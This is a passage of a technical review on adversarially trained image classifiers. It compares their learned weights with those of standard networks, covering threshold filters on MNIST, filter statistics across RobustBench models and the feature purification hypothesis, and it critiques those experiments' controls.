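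Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small norm-limited changes as "necessary but not sufficient", while Tramèr and colleagues argue that pursuing it can be harmful. The two views are compatible when no change within the budget alters an image's correct label, because a robust classifier then ignores only changes that it should ignore. The MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 clearly allow changes that alter the correct label, and Bartoldson and colleagues' results suggest that the CIFAR-10 budget does too for some images.

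Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. However, they looked for invalid images only among the network's errors, and removing errors can only raise a score. People would also have to check the altered images on which the network kept its original answer, because some of those may now show something else. They would need to repeat this work for every new network, since the attack produces different images for each one.

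## Comparing the weights of standard and adversarially trained networks

The weights of a standard network and an adversarially trained one can differ for many reasons besides the kind of training, so a comparison needs to control for those other reasons.

### What a fair comparison needs

The two networks should share an architecture, training images, data augmentation, training length and weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which pushes weights the network doesn't need towards zero. If the standard network trained longer or with more weight decay, it could end up with more near-zero weights for that reason alone.

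The architecture also has to be large enough for both kinds of training. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, trained a small network on MNIST handwritten digits. It reached 98.25% clean accuracy with standard training but only 11.35% with adversarial training, which is the score for labelling every test image "1". Comparing the weights of these two small networks would have meant comparing a working classifier with a broken one. Adversarial training worked only when the network was at least four times as wide.

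Random starting weights cause differences too, so each kind of training needs several runs. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) retrained CIFAR-10 networks with new random seeds and measured how much the mix of filter shapes changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The change was below 0.00053 for the ResNet-9 architecture and below 0.026 for MobileNetV2. A difference between standard and adversarial training means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same kind of training.

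Researchers can train the two networks separately or continue training a finished standard network on adversarial examples. With separate training, the fifth filter in one network has no particular relation to the fifth in the other, because swapping two filters, along with the connections that carry their outputs, doesn't change what a network computes. Researchers can therefore compare separately trained networks only by overall properties, such as how many filters are near zero or how varied the filters are.

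When adversarial training starts from a network that has already had standard training, each filter keeps its place, so researchers can subtract its old weights from its new ones. Work on feature purification, the idea that adversarial training cleans up filters already learned, uses this design. However, the final weights may stay close to the starting ones, and so differ from what adversarial training would produce from scratch. A good control is a second copy of the starting network that continues standard training for the same number of steps.

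Retraining only part of a network can show which changes matter for robustness. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) kept the filters fixed and retuned only the batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output. Filters learned on adversarial examples worked well on clean images after this retuning. But retuning on adversarial examples did not make filters learned on clean images robust, and accuracy under 2,000-step PGD was 0%.

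### What raw weights can show

The weights of a first-layer filter multiply pixel values directly, so a researcher can display them as a small image and see what the filter responds to. After standard training, many of these images show edges at various angles or blobs of colour.

Deeper filters are much harder to read because they act on the outputs of other filters, and there are too many to inspect one by one. A layer with 640 inputs and 640 outputs, the width of the last layers in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, has a separate 3-by-3 filter for each input-output pair, or 409,600 in all. Researchers therefore describe deeper layers with summary measures.

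The size of a weight can also be a misleading measure of its importance, and small weights may still matter. If batch normalisation follows a layer, multiplying all the weights behind one output by ten has almost no effect, because the normalisation cancels the increase.

### Three filters out of 32

Mądry and colleagues could inspect most of their MNIST network by eye. It has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. They compared one network trained in the standard way with two trained adversarially at ε = 0.3, which differed from each other only in their random starting weights.

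In the standard network's first layer, no filter stood out from the rest. Both adversarially trained networks used only three of the 32 filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter just multiplies one pixel value x by a constant α. After the bias and the ReLU, its output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)$$

The output is zero unless x is greater than β/α, so the filter acts as a brightness threshold.

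Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, worked out the approximate filters of one of these networks. Two filters have a threshold of 0.3, with α at about 0.6 and 1.34, and a third has a threshold of 0.7, with α at about 0.86. They describe the weights of the other filters as very small rather than exactly zero. The table shows what an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can do to two of the three outputs.

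| Original pixel | Pixel under attack | ReLU(0.6(x − 0.3)) | ReLU(0.86(x − 0.7)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 (grey) | 0.05 to 0.65 | 0 to 0.21 | 0 |
| 1 (white) | 0.7 to 1 | 0.24 to 0.42 | 0 to 0.26 |

The attacker can raise the grey pixel to at most 0.65, so no allowed change activates the filter in the last column, whose threshold is 0.7. The same is true of any pixel below β/α − ε, which for this filter is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Mądry and colleagues give the limit as β − ε, which is exact only when α is 1. The two thresholds, 0.3 and 0.7, equal ε and 1 − ε, where ε is the training budget. The attacker therefore can't make a black pixel activate either filter, or stop a white pixel from activating the filter with the lower threshold.

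The second layer has 64 × 32 = 2,048 small filters, one for each input-output pair. Only the 192 that take input from the three active first-layer filters matter. Mądry and colleagues found the weights in this layer relatively sparse, with a much wider range of values than in the standard network.

In the output layer, the weights were similar in all three networks, but the biases differed. A bias raises or lowers a category's score by the same amount for every image. In both adversarially trained networks, the biases varied widely between digits, in a similar pattern. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially vulnerable to attack and that the networks therefore learned to predict them less readily.

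Two different random starts led to the same features, so the features are probably not an accident of one run. But this comparison covers only three networks with one architecture on one dataset.

### The hand-built version

Mądry and colleagues also tried to build these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

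The features were therefore not enough to make a network robust, at least as they were built. Judging from the table, one possible reason is that thresholding removes every change to a black pixel but still lets an attacker cut a white pixel's output from 0.42 to 0.24. The later layers have to tolerate that loss, and training without adversarial examples does not optimize them to do so.

### A weakness visible in the weights

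The thresholds also help explain why gradient attacks under ℓ2 do so badly against this kind of network. Tramèr and Boneh point out that most MNIST pixels are black, so nearly all the threshold filters start out inactive and have zero gradient. An ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past 0.3, but the gradient gives no information about which ones to choose. Gradient attacks lose little under ℓ∞ with a limit of 0.3, because no allowed change could push a black pixel past the threshold.

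Their own network, trained against ℓ∞ changes in the same way, classified 78.1% of images correctly under ℓ2 PGD and 14.0% under the gradient-free Boundary Attack. Inspecting the first-layer weights would have given an evaluator reason to distrust the 78.1% before running the Boundary Attack.

### Measuring 616 million filters

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, made a much larger comparison. They collected 71 robust networks from RobustBench's ℓ∞ rankings, with 13 architectures and about 616 million 3-by-3 filters. They also trained a standard network for each architecture, but replaced the ImageNet ones with published networks because theirs performed poorly.

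Their first measure is sparsity. A filter counts as sparse if its largest weight, ignoring signs, is at most one hundredth of the largest weight in its layer. If the layer's largest weight is 0.5, a filter is sparse when all nine of its weights are between −0.005 and 0.005. For a layer with n filters,

$$\text{sparsity}=\frac{\text{number of sparse filters}}{n}$$

The next step is to find the main patterns among the remaining filters, using principal component analysis. To compare shapes rather than sizes, Gavrikov and Keuper divide each filter by its largest absolute weight. They write each filter as a row of nine numbers in a table W, subtract the column averages W̄, and factor the result:

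$$W-\bar W=U\Sigma V^{T}$$

The rows of Vᵀ are nine 3-by-3 patterns, called principal components. Adding these patterns in the right proportions, along with the average filter, rebuilds any filter in the table. The proportions for each filter, called its coefficients, come from U. The numbers σᵢ on the diagonal of Σ give the share of the variation that each pattern accounts for:

$$\hat a_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

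Variance entropy measures how evenly the variation in a layer is spread over the nine patterns. For this measure, they analyse each layer separately and leave the filters at their original sizes:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{9}\hat a_i\log_{10}\hat a_i$$

H is 0 if every filter is a multiple of the same pattern, and log₁₀ 9, or 0.954, if all nine patterns contribute equally. If one pattern accounts for 67% of the variation and the other eight share the rest equally, H is about 0.57. Untrained layers with random weights have values close to the maximum, so a higher value is not always better.

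Orthogonality measures how much the layer's outputs duplicate one another. All the filters that feed one output form a filterbank. Gavrikov and Keuper write each filterbank as one long row and scale it to length 1. With c filterbanks as the rows of W,

$$\text{orthogonality}=1-\frac{\lVert WW^{T}-I\rVert_1}{c\,(c-1)}$$

Orthogonality is 1 minus the average overlap between pairs of different filterbanks, where an overlap of 0 means the two are at right angles and 1 means they are parallel. If three filterbanks have pairwise overlaps of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.2 and the orthogonality is 0.8. Wide layers score high almost automatically, because long random rows are nearly at right angles. With 640 inputs, each filterbank is a row of 5,760 numbers, and random filterbanks would score about 0.99.

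Finally, they compare the coefficients of robust and standard networks. For each pattern i they make two histograms, Pᵢ for the robust filters and Qᵢ for the standard ones, and calculate a divergence:

$$D=\sum_i \hat a_i\sum_x\big(P_i(x)-Q_i(x)\big)\log\frac{P_i(x)}{Q_i(x)}$$

D is 0 if the histograms are identical. For example, with one pattern and two histogram bars, if the robust filters split 50–50 between the bars and the standard filters split 80–20, D is about 0.42 using natural logarithms.

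### Where the filters differ

The principal components were nearly the same for robust and standard networks. One component accounted for 67% of the variation among standard filters, while the variation among robust filters was spread more evenly across the components. The table gives the divergences, with average figures for the networks.

| Dataset | 3-by-3 filters per network | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, robust | Robust accuracy, robust | Divergence |
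|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.1 million | 92.2% | 86.9% | 56.7% | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.3 million | 72.7% | 62.2% | 29.0% | 0.16 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 million | 78.5% | 60.7% | 30.8% | 0.01 |

The CIFAR-10 divergence is about 20 times the largest difference that Gavrikov and Keuper found between retrained copies of MobileNetV2. The ImageNet divergence is smaller than that difference, so it could be due to chance. This comparison is rough, because the retraining test used single CIFAR-10 networks and kept the sparse filters.

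To compare networks of different depths, Gavrikov and Keuper divided each into tenths. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the filter shapes of standard and adversarially trained networks differed most in the last fifth of the network. On ImageNet, they differed most 70% to 80% of the way through.

The early layers of standard and robust networks differed only slightly, except for the first layer. In almost all the robust CIFAR networks, many first-layer filters took a weighted sum of one pixel's colour values and ignored its neighbours. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that with a ReLU these filters act as thresholds, as they do on MNIST. In one network, they showed that such filters removed an attack's changes from parts of the picture, such as a cat or the background. They left out the ImageNet networks' first layers, which use larger filters.

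The other measures also differed by depth:

- **Sparsity** varied greatly between standard networks. It was lower in robust networks at most depths, with exceptions in the first layers and, on CIFAR-10, the deepest ones.
- **Variance entropy** fell in the deeper layers of both kinds of network, but the fall began later and was smaller in robust ones. Many of the deepest standard filters looked like simple blurs, while the robust ones had more varied shapes.
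- **Orthogonality** rose with depth in robust networks until the last tenth. In standard networks it eventually began to fall.

All these differences were smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and smallest on ImageNet.

The filters within each layer can become more varied without the layers' work becoming more varied. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2020) compared the outputs of different layers in networks that read chest X-rays. After adversarial training with ordinary batch normalisation, the first 35 layers, about 65% of the network, produced very similar information. Distant layers were much less alike in the standard network.

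### Other possible causes

Adversarial training may not explain all of these differences. Some of the robust networks were trained on extra images, unlike the standard networks that Gavrikov and Keuper trained, and the more varied data could have produced more varied filters. The robust networks also came from many research groups with their own training settings, including weight decay.

The evidence is weaker than the number of filters implies, because the 616 million robust filters come from only 71 networks and filters from the same network are not independent. The comparison also includes only one standard network per architecture, so it gives no estimate of how much standard networks vary. Networks with more filters have more influence on the pooled histograms.

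The trend across datasets is even less certain because the ImageNet networks had fewer 3-by-3 filters, were tested against smaller perturbations, and were compared with standard networks from a different source. Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that smaller architectures and lower robustness may explain the small divergence on ImageNet.

They also offer spare capacity as an explanation. CIFAR-10 is easy for a large network with standard training, which may leave many filters unused. In *CNN Filter DB*, they found many sparse filters in oversized CIFAR networks and attributed them to regularisation such as weight decay. Adversarial training is harder and may put those filters to use. Harder datasets would have the same effect on standard networks, which would explain why the differences shrink from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. Training networks of several sizes both ways on each dataset would test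 this.

### Sparser on MNIST, less sparse on CIFAR

Adversarial training left Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with far fewer active filters, but robust CIFAR networks generally had fewer sparse filters than standard ones. These results conflict partly because the comparisons count different things. A 3-by-3 filter with one large weight and eight zeros is sparse when counting individual weights, but not by Gavrikov and Keuper's definition, which requires all nine weights to be small. A first layer made entirely of single-pixel filters could therefore have a sparsity of zero by their definition.

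Ye and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of a VGG-16 network for CIFAR at full, half and quarter size. They counted individual weights and also found fewer zeros after adversarial training, so the counting method does not explain everything.

The difference between the images is a more likely explanation. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so a few brightness thresholds remove most of the attack while losing little information about the digit. This doesn't work on photographs, so a network needs other ways to resist an attack, which may take more filters.

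The first layers agree better across datasets. Single-pixel filters appeared in the robust networks for digits and for CIFAR photographs.

Experiments that deliberately remove weights have had mixed results. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *HYDRA* that robust accuracy fell faster than clean accuracy as networks became sparser, while Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) report in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* that sparsity can improve robustness. Ye and colleagues pruned a larger digit network during adversarial training to the size of the one that had failed, and it reached 96.22% clean accuracy and 89.41% accuracy under attack. A small network can therefore be robust even when adversarial training from scratch cannot produce it.

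### Why ℓ∞ training shrinks weak weights

For a network with a single layer, there is a mathematical reason to expect sparser weights. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied classifiers that add up weighted pixel values, like the linear cat-and-dog classifier. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let the loss be g(−y⟨w, x⟩), where ⟨w, x⟩ is the weighted sum and g is a convex function that never decreases. The worst ℓ∞ attack moves every pixel by ε against the correct answer, so the loss becomes

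$$g\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1-y\langle w,x\rangle\big)$$

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Every non-zero weight now adds a penalty, because an attacker can exploit it. A weight is worth keeping only if its pixel helps classification enough to outweigh that penalty.

To measure how much a pixel helps, Chalasani and colleagues first shift its values so that the cat and dog averages are equally far from zero on opposite sides. The pixel's strength aᵢ is then the average of y times its value. Suppose that, once the label is known, the pixel's value is independent of all the others, and that its weight is positive. With a learning rate of 1, an average training step changes the weight by at most

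$$\bar g'\,(a_i-\varepsilon)$$

where ḡ′ is the average slope of g. Take a slope of 0.5 and a budget of 0.1. For a weak pixel with a strength of 0.05, the limit is 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.1) = −0.025, so its weight shrinks on average. With standard training ε is zero and the limit is +0.025, so the weight can grow. For a strong pixel with a strength of 0.3, the limit under adversarial training is +0.1, and its weight grows as long as it is small enough.

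An ordinary penalty on the sum of absolute weights also shrinks small weights, but its pull toward zero stays constant. In adversarial training, the pull is proportional to the slope of the loss, so with the usual logistic loss it weakens as the classifier learns to resist the attack.

The theorem describes one average training step, not the final weights. It extends to groups of pixels that are independent of the remaining pixels given the label. However, neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related, so such a group might have to include most of the image.

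The same arithmetic may help explain the single-pixel filters in the first layers of deep networks. An edge detector with three weights of +1 on the white side of an edge and three of −1 on the black side has an output of 3. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can lower that output by 0.6, or 20%. A filter with a single weight of 1 on a white pixel has an output of 1, which the same attacker can lower by only 10%. Deeper layers do not take pixels as input, so this calculation does not apply to them.

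Chalasani and colleagues also tested deep networks, but they measured how many pixels influence the output rather than how many weights are near zero. They scored each pixel's contribution to the output and used the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how concentrated the contributions were. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index by 0.081, compared with 0.022 for standard training with a penalty on absolute weights. On MNIST, the increases were 0.06 and 0.004. They conclude that in deep networks this concentration need not come from sparse weights. A robust CIFAR network could therefore rely on fewer pixels than a standard one while having fewer near-zero filters.

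## The feature purification experiment

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) gave networks standard training followed by adversarial training, and compared each neuron's weights before and after the adversarial training. They did this to test their idea about why standard training leaves networks vulnerable, which is that each neuron learns to respond mainly to one feature of the images, but its weights also contain tiny amounts of a great many other features, called a dense mixture. In their view, adversarial training mostly removes this mixture, which they call feature purification, while adding hardly any new features and discarding hardly any old ones.

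### Images as sums of a few features

To make the idea precise, Allen-Zhu and Li use a sparse-coding model, a long-established way to describe images mathematically:

$$x=Mz+\xi$$

Here x is an image with d values. The columns M₁ to M_d of the matrix M are the features, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. The list z gives the amount of each feature in the image, and ξ is noise. Each image contains only a few features, so only about k of the d entries in z are non-zero, each with a size between 1/√k and 1 and a random sign. The label is one of two categories, given by the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z. The weights w*_j are similar in size, so every feature matters about equally to the labels overall.

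After standard training, many neurons have weights of roughly this form, apart from an overall scale:

$$w\approx M_j+\Theta\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)\sum_{j'\neq j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'}$$

The first term is the neuron's main feature and the sum is the dense mixture. The symbol Θ(k/d) means k/d multiplied by some constant.

### A small mixture with a large effect

If d = 10,000, k = 50 and all the constants are one, the mixture contains 0.005 of each of the 9,999 other features. Because the features are at right angles to each other, the mixture's length is 0.005 × √9,999, or about 0.5, which is half the length of the main feature.

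A typical clean image contains 50 features, each of size about 1/√50, or 0.14. Each feature changes the mixture's response by about 0.0007, up or down. Most of these effects cancel, leaving a total of about 0.005. An attacker can instead change all 10,000 features slightly, each in the direction that matches the mixture, so that all the effects add up.

| Input, of length about 1 | Response of the main feature | Response of the mixture |
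|---|---|---|
| Clean image that contains the main feature | 0.14 | About 0.005 |
| Clean image without it | 0 | About 0.005 |
| Change along the dense direction | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The mixture responds 100 times as strongly to the dense change as to a clean image of the same length. This matters if the response exceeds the neuron's threshold. A robust network in this model can use a threshold of about 1/(2√k), here 0.07, which lets a real feature through at 0.14 and blocks weaker signals. A dense change of length 0.2 produces a response of 0.1 through the mixture, enough to activate neurons whose main features are absent from the image. Without the mixture, the same change would produce a response of only 0.002. The attack also affects many neurons at once, and their errors favour the same wrong label.

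The cosine between the mixed weights and the pure ones is 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.89. Removing the mixture rotates the weights by only 27 degrees but makes the neuron about 50 times less sensitive to the dense change. Cosine similarity weights all directions equally, but an attacker chooses the most damaging one. The linear cat-and-dog classifier was vulnerable for the same reason, though its small effects came from pixels rather than features.

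### How standard training creates the mixture

Each step of standard training moves the weights in a direction that agrees with the labels on average. In this model, that direction includes a little of every feature, because every feature helps to determine the label. A mixture of features therefore builds up in each neuron. This mixture barely affects the output on clean images, so training does almost nothing to remove it. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, standard training would add a mixture even to neurons that started out as pure features.

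A neuron's main feature depends on its random starting weights. If they happen to match one feature slightly better than the rest, that feature grows fastest. The mixture hardly depends on the starting weights, so separately trained networks acquire similar mixtures. This would explain why adversarial examples built on one network often fool another.

### What the theorems prove

Allen-Zhu and Li prove their results for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained on sparse-coding data, as d becomes very large. Standard training gives nearly perfect clean accuracy but robust accuracy near zero, even with unlimited data and extremely long training. Adversarial training from those weights with a one-step gradient attack then makes robust accuracy nearly perfect. This holds for every ℓ2 change to the input up to a limit slightly below 1/√k, including changes that the training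 attack would not find. Summed over all neurons, the squared change in the weights during adversarial training is a vanishing share of their total squared size.

They also show that the thresholds are necessary, because a linear classifier for this data fails under ℓ2 changes of about 1/√d (0.01 in the example), while a network with thresholds can resist changes approaching 1/√k (0.14).

The proofs simplify the training by keeping the output weights fixed and giving all neurons the same threshold, which rises on a set schedule. The theorems do not identify the exact features left after adversarial training, because they allow for many kinds of training attack, including poor ones. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the mixture's effect must be gone when the network resists every change within the limit.

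### Measuring the change in a neuron

For deep networks, where nobody knows the true features, Allen-Zhu and Li measure the absolute cosine similarity between two lists of weights:

$$\theta(w,w')=\frac{|\langle w,w'\rangle|}{\lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert w'\rVert_2}$$

It is 1 if one list is a multiple of the other and 0 if they are at right angles. Feature purification predicts these values for most neurons:

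| Weights compared | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|
| Same neuron, at initialisation and after standard training | Below about 0.2 |
| Same neuron, at initialisation and after adversarial training | Below about 0.2 |
| Same neuron, after standard and after adversarial training | Above about 0.8 |
| Two different neurons | Below about 0.2 |

The limits of 0.2 and 0.8 are illustrative, since the theorems only establish that the values approach 0 and 1 as d grows. For comparison, a first-layer filter in the experiment's AlexNet has 363 weights, and two random lists of that length typically have a similarity of about 0.05. A similarity of 0.8 also allows more than a slight change, since 36% of the new weights' squared length is then at right angles to the old weights, compared with 20% in the worked example.

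### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Allen-Zhu and Li trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and two deeper networks, ResNet-16 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10. They used four attacks in training. The two ℓ∞ attacks had budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 and took seven PGD steps. The two ℓ2 attacks had budgets of 0.5 and 1 and added random noise to the images. The stronger ℓ2 attack took four PGD steps and used two noise samples per image. The table gives ResNet-34's clean accuracy, followed by its accuracy under the attack.

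| Attack | Standard training | Adversarial training from random weights | Adversarial training from standard weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 93.9%; 0.0% | 82.3%; 61.4% | 83.9%; 61.9% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.9%; 0.0% | 71.6%; 45.7% | 73.7%; 46.0% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.9%; 0.0% | 78.3%; 59.8% | 79.2%; 60.0% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 93.9%; 0.0% | 64.3%; 42.3% | 65.5%; 42.2% |

Most adversarial training starts from random weights. This experiment started from standard weights instead, and the final network was about as good.

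To study one layer of ResNet-34 at a time, they used a procedure with three training stages:

1. Train the whole network adversarially for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). Then freeze every layer before the chosen one, and give the chosen layer and all later layers new random weights.
2. Give the unfrozen layers 50 epochs of standard training.
3. Train the same layers adversarially for up to 50 more epochs.

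They recorded the chosen layer's weights just after the random reset, after stage 2 and after stage 3. The earlier layers stayed frozen, so the chosen layer received the same input for any given image in stages 2 and 3, which makes its weights easier to compare.

Allen-Zhu and Li used the ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1 for the cosine measurements. After stage 2, ResNet-34 had a clean accuracy above 80% and a robust accuracy of 0%, even though its frozen layers came from a robust network. After stage 3, its clean accuracy was above 65% and its robust accuracy above 42%. They report that the cosine similarities followed the predicted pattern in both AlexNet and ResNet-34.

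### Pictures of what neurons respond to

A high cosine similarity shows that a neuron changed little, but not what it lost, so Allen-Zhu and Li also visualised what individual neurons respond to. They started from a random image and took 2,000 gradient steps to increase one neuron's output, while pulling the image's colours towards grey. In deep layers of networks with standard training, this usually produces meaningless patterns. After adversarial training, it produced recognisable shapes, such as parts of cars.

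If the pictures come from two complete networks, any layer up to the chosen neuron could have caused the difference between them. The three-stage procedure avoids this problem by using the same earlier layers for both pictures. With this procedure, pictures from the ninth to the 29th layers were clearer after adversarial training, but judging whether a picture shows a pure feature is subjective.

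### Rebuilding images from a few features

The sparse-coding model also implies that a few pure features should be enough to rebuild an image. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on 100 images with Lasso, a method that looks for a combination of features that is close to the image but uses few of them:

$$\min_u\;\lVert Wu-x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert u\rVert_1$$

The columns of W are the network's first-layer features, u gives the amount of each, and a larger λ forces more of those amounts to zero. Rebuilding the images took fewer non-zero amounts with features from adversarial training than with features from standard training. In the AlexNet examples shown, at most about 4% of the amounts were non-zero on average.

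The next test used the robust features to rebuild adversarial changes instead of images. Rebuilding changes made to fool a standard network took more features than rebuilding changes made to fool a robust one, as the theory predicts. The robust features could reproduce both kinds of change almost exactly, so the difference was not due to patterns they could not represent.

This second comparison favours the robust network, though. The gradient with respect to an image is always a weighted sum of the network's first-layer filters. An ℓ2 attack on the robust network therefore builds its changes mostly from the same features that Allen-Zhu and Li used to reconstruct those changes. Repeating the test with the standard network's features, or with a set taken from neither network, would show how much this affects the result.

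### Early stopping

Allen-Zhu and Li ended stage 3 as soon as clean and robust accuracy matched their stage 1 levels, usually before 50 epochs. They explain that with weight decay, running stage 3 indefinitely could change individual neurons too much, and two neurons could even swap places. A swap would lower the cosine similarity without changing what the network computes.

But stopping early also keeps the weights close to their starting values, and the measurement is supposed to test whether they stay close. The experiment shows that a network can become as robust as the one from stage 1 with only a moderate change to the chosen layer, but not that the change would stay moderate if adversarial training continued. Running stage 3 for longer and matching each new neuron with the most similar old one could have separated a swap from a real change.

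The frozen layers may also leave less for the chosen layer to change. They come from an adversarially trained network, so they may already remove much of what an attacker would exploit. This problem does not affect AlexNet's first layer, which has no layers before it.

### Missing controls

The experiment has no control copy that continues standard training instead of stage 3. High similarity after retraining is common. *HufuNet* (2021), which describes a watermark for neural networks, reports that after ordinary retraining, the weights behind an output stayed much more similar to their own earlier values than to those behind other outputs. If a control copy also had similarities above 0.8, those values would not be specific to adversarial training.

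A second test would examine the direction in which the weights change. In the simplified formula, all neurons have nearly the same mixture. Subtracting the weights after stage 3 from those after stage 2 should therefore give similar results for different neurons, or a few groups of similar results if each of the ten categories has its own mixture. Random drift would not produce this pattern.

A shared mixture should also make different neurons more alike. In the worked example, two neurons with different main features have a similarity of about 0.2 before purification and zero after it. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest a limit of 0.2 for different neurons, so checking only that the values are below it could miss the effect. The change from stage 2 to stage 3 would be more informative.

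### How strong the attacks were

The robust accuracies were measured with short attacks. Judging by how Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network performed under longer attacks, the 46.0% at 8/255 is probably a few points too high. The four-step ℓ2 attack may overstate accuracy by more. Stronger attacks would probably not remove the whole gain over 0.0%, because robustness from ordinary adversarial training has generally held up under stronger tests. But accuracy under these short attacks also determined when stage 3 ended. If the attacks missed many adversarial examples, a layer could have reached the target while it was less robust than it appeared, and with less change to its weights than it would have needed under stronger attacks.

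### Purified nodes in pre-training

Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) reached a related result in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*. They used a similar sparse-coding model, but compared the best possible networks instead of following the training step by step. Many networks have nearly the lowest possible loss on clean data, but among these, only those in which almost every hidden neuron has a single feature also come close to the lowest loss under attack.

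In their explanation, a neuron with several features activates when any one of them is present, which lets an attacker also use the absent ones. By their formula, an attack raises the loss about twice as much if each neuron has four features instead of one.

The theory also extends to contrastive learning, which trains a network without category labels to recognise whether two images are versions of the same picture. In this setting, purification comes from attacks on pairs of different pictures. If two versions of a picture have the same features, a feature that the attacker adds to one is absent from the other, so it has little effect on the comparison.

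Xing and colleagues then tested whether robustness carries over to a new task. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under PGD at 8/255.

| First training | Training of the new last layer | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Standard | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
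| Adversarial | Original layer kept | 81.0% | 49.5% |
| Adversarial | Standard | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | Standard | 83.1% | 39.3% |

The network kept most of its robustness when only its last layer was replaced and trained with standard training. In the three-stage experiment, standard training removed all of the robustness, but it also retrained hidden layers. Both results fit the idea that robustness depends on the hidden features, but they don't show that those features are pure. The direct evidence for purity is a set of pictures of the first-layer filters. The filters from adversarial training have fewer colours, and some are concentrated on a few pixels.

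### Theories that predict larger changes

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) gives an account that conflicts with purification, although Yuanzhi Li also co-wrote the feature purification paper. It divides each image into patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature, such as a cat's ears, and many contain a weak, non-robust one, such as faint texture. In standard training, the network mainly learns the weak features because they appear in more patches. Adversarial training stops the network from learning the weak features any further and strengthens its learning of the robust ones.

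In the simulation, each image has one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1. Early learning speed depends on the sum of the cubed strengths, which is 15 for the non-robust feature and 8 for the robust one, so the network learns the non-robust feature faster at first. The attacker's budget is 1.2, enough to cancel a patch of strength 1 but not one of strength 2. Under adversarial training, the network still learned the non-robust feature first, and robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150. Then the robust feature began to grow and robust accuracy rose.

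Li and Li found the same tendencies on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but the test is partly circular. They made the "non-robust" images by matching the hidden-layer outputs of a standard network, and the "robust" images by matching those of an adversarially trained one. A network could be expected to do well on images made using a network trained the same way.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied data in which each category consists of several separate clusters. They proved that standard training of a network with one hidden layer makes each neuron an average of the centres of its category's clusters. With k clusters in d dimensions, a change of order √(d/k) fools this network. A network with a separate neuron for each cluster can withstand changes of order √d, which is about seven times larger for 50 clusters.

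They propose more detailed labels as a remedy. If the labels identify the cluster and not only the category, standard training produces the robust network without using adversarial examples. They also found that finer labels improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

These theories imply very different changes in the weights. The table compares a typical neuron after standard training with a robust one, using small illustrative numbers and features at right angles.

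| Theory | After standard training | Robust neuron | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | One main feature and a dense mixture | The main feature | 0.89 |
| Xing and colleagues | Four features of equal size | One of the four | 0.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Average of 25 cluster centres | One centre | 0.2 |
| Li and Li | Mostly a non-robust feature | Mostly a robust feature | Near 0 |

The values above 0.8 on CIFAR-10 therefore support the original theory only if they hold up under longer training and in a comparison with continued standard training. None of these later papers reports such a test.

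Other work has assumed that the theory is correct. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, use the dense-mixture formula to explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. They argue that each newly learned feature brings a mixture that training has not yet removed, so learning a second feature for a category can raise the loss under attack, and the network may never learn that feature. They also describe k as the number of image categories, but in the original formula k is the number of features active in an image.

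### Mixtures and superposition

Another explanation for adversarial vulnerability is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Each feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can add up these small effects.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units. Adversarial training reduced the number of features the networks represented. In one pair of networks, features overlapped about twice as much in the network trained without it.

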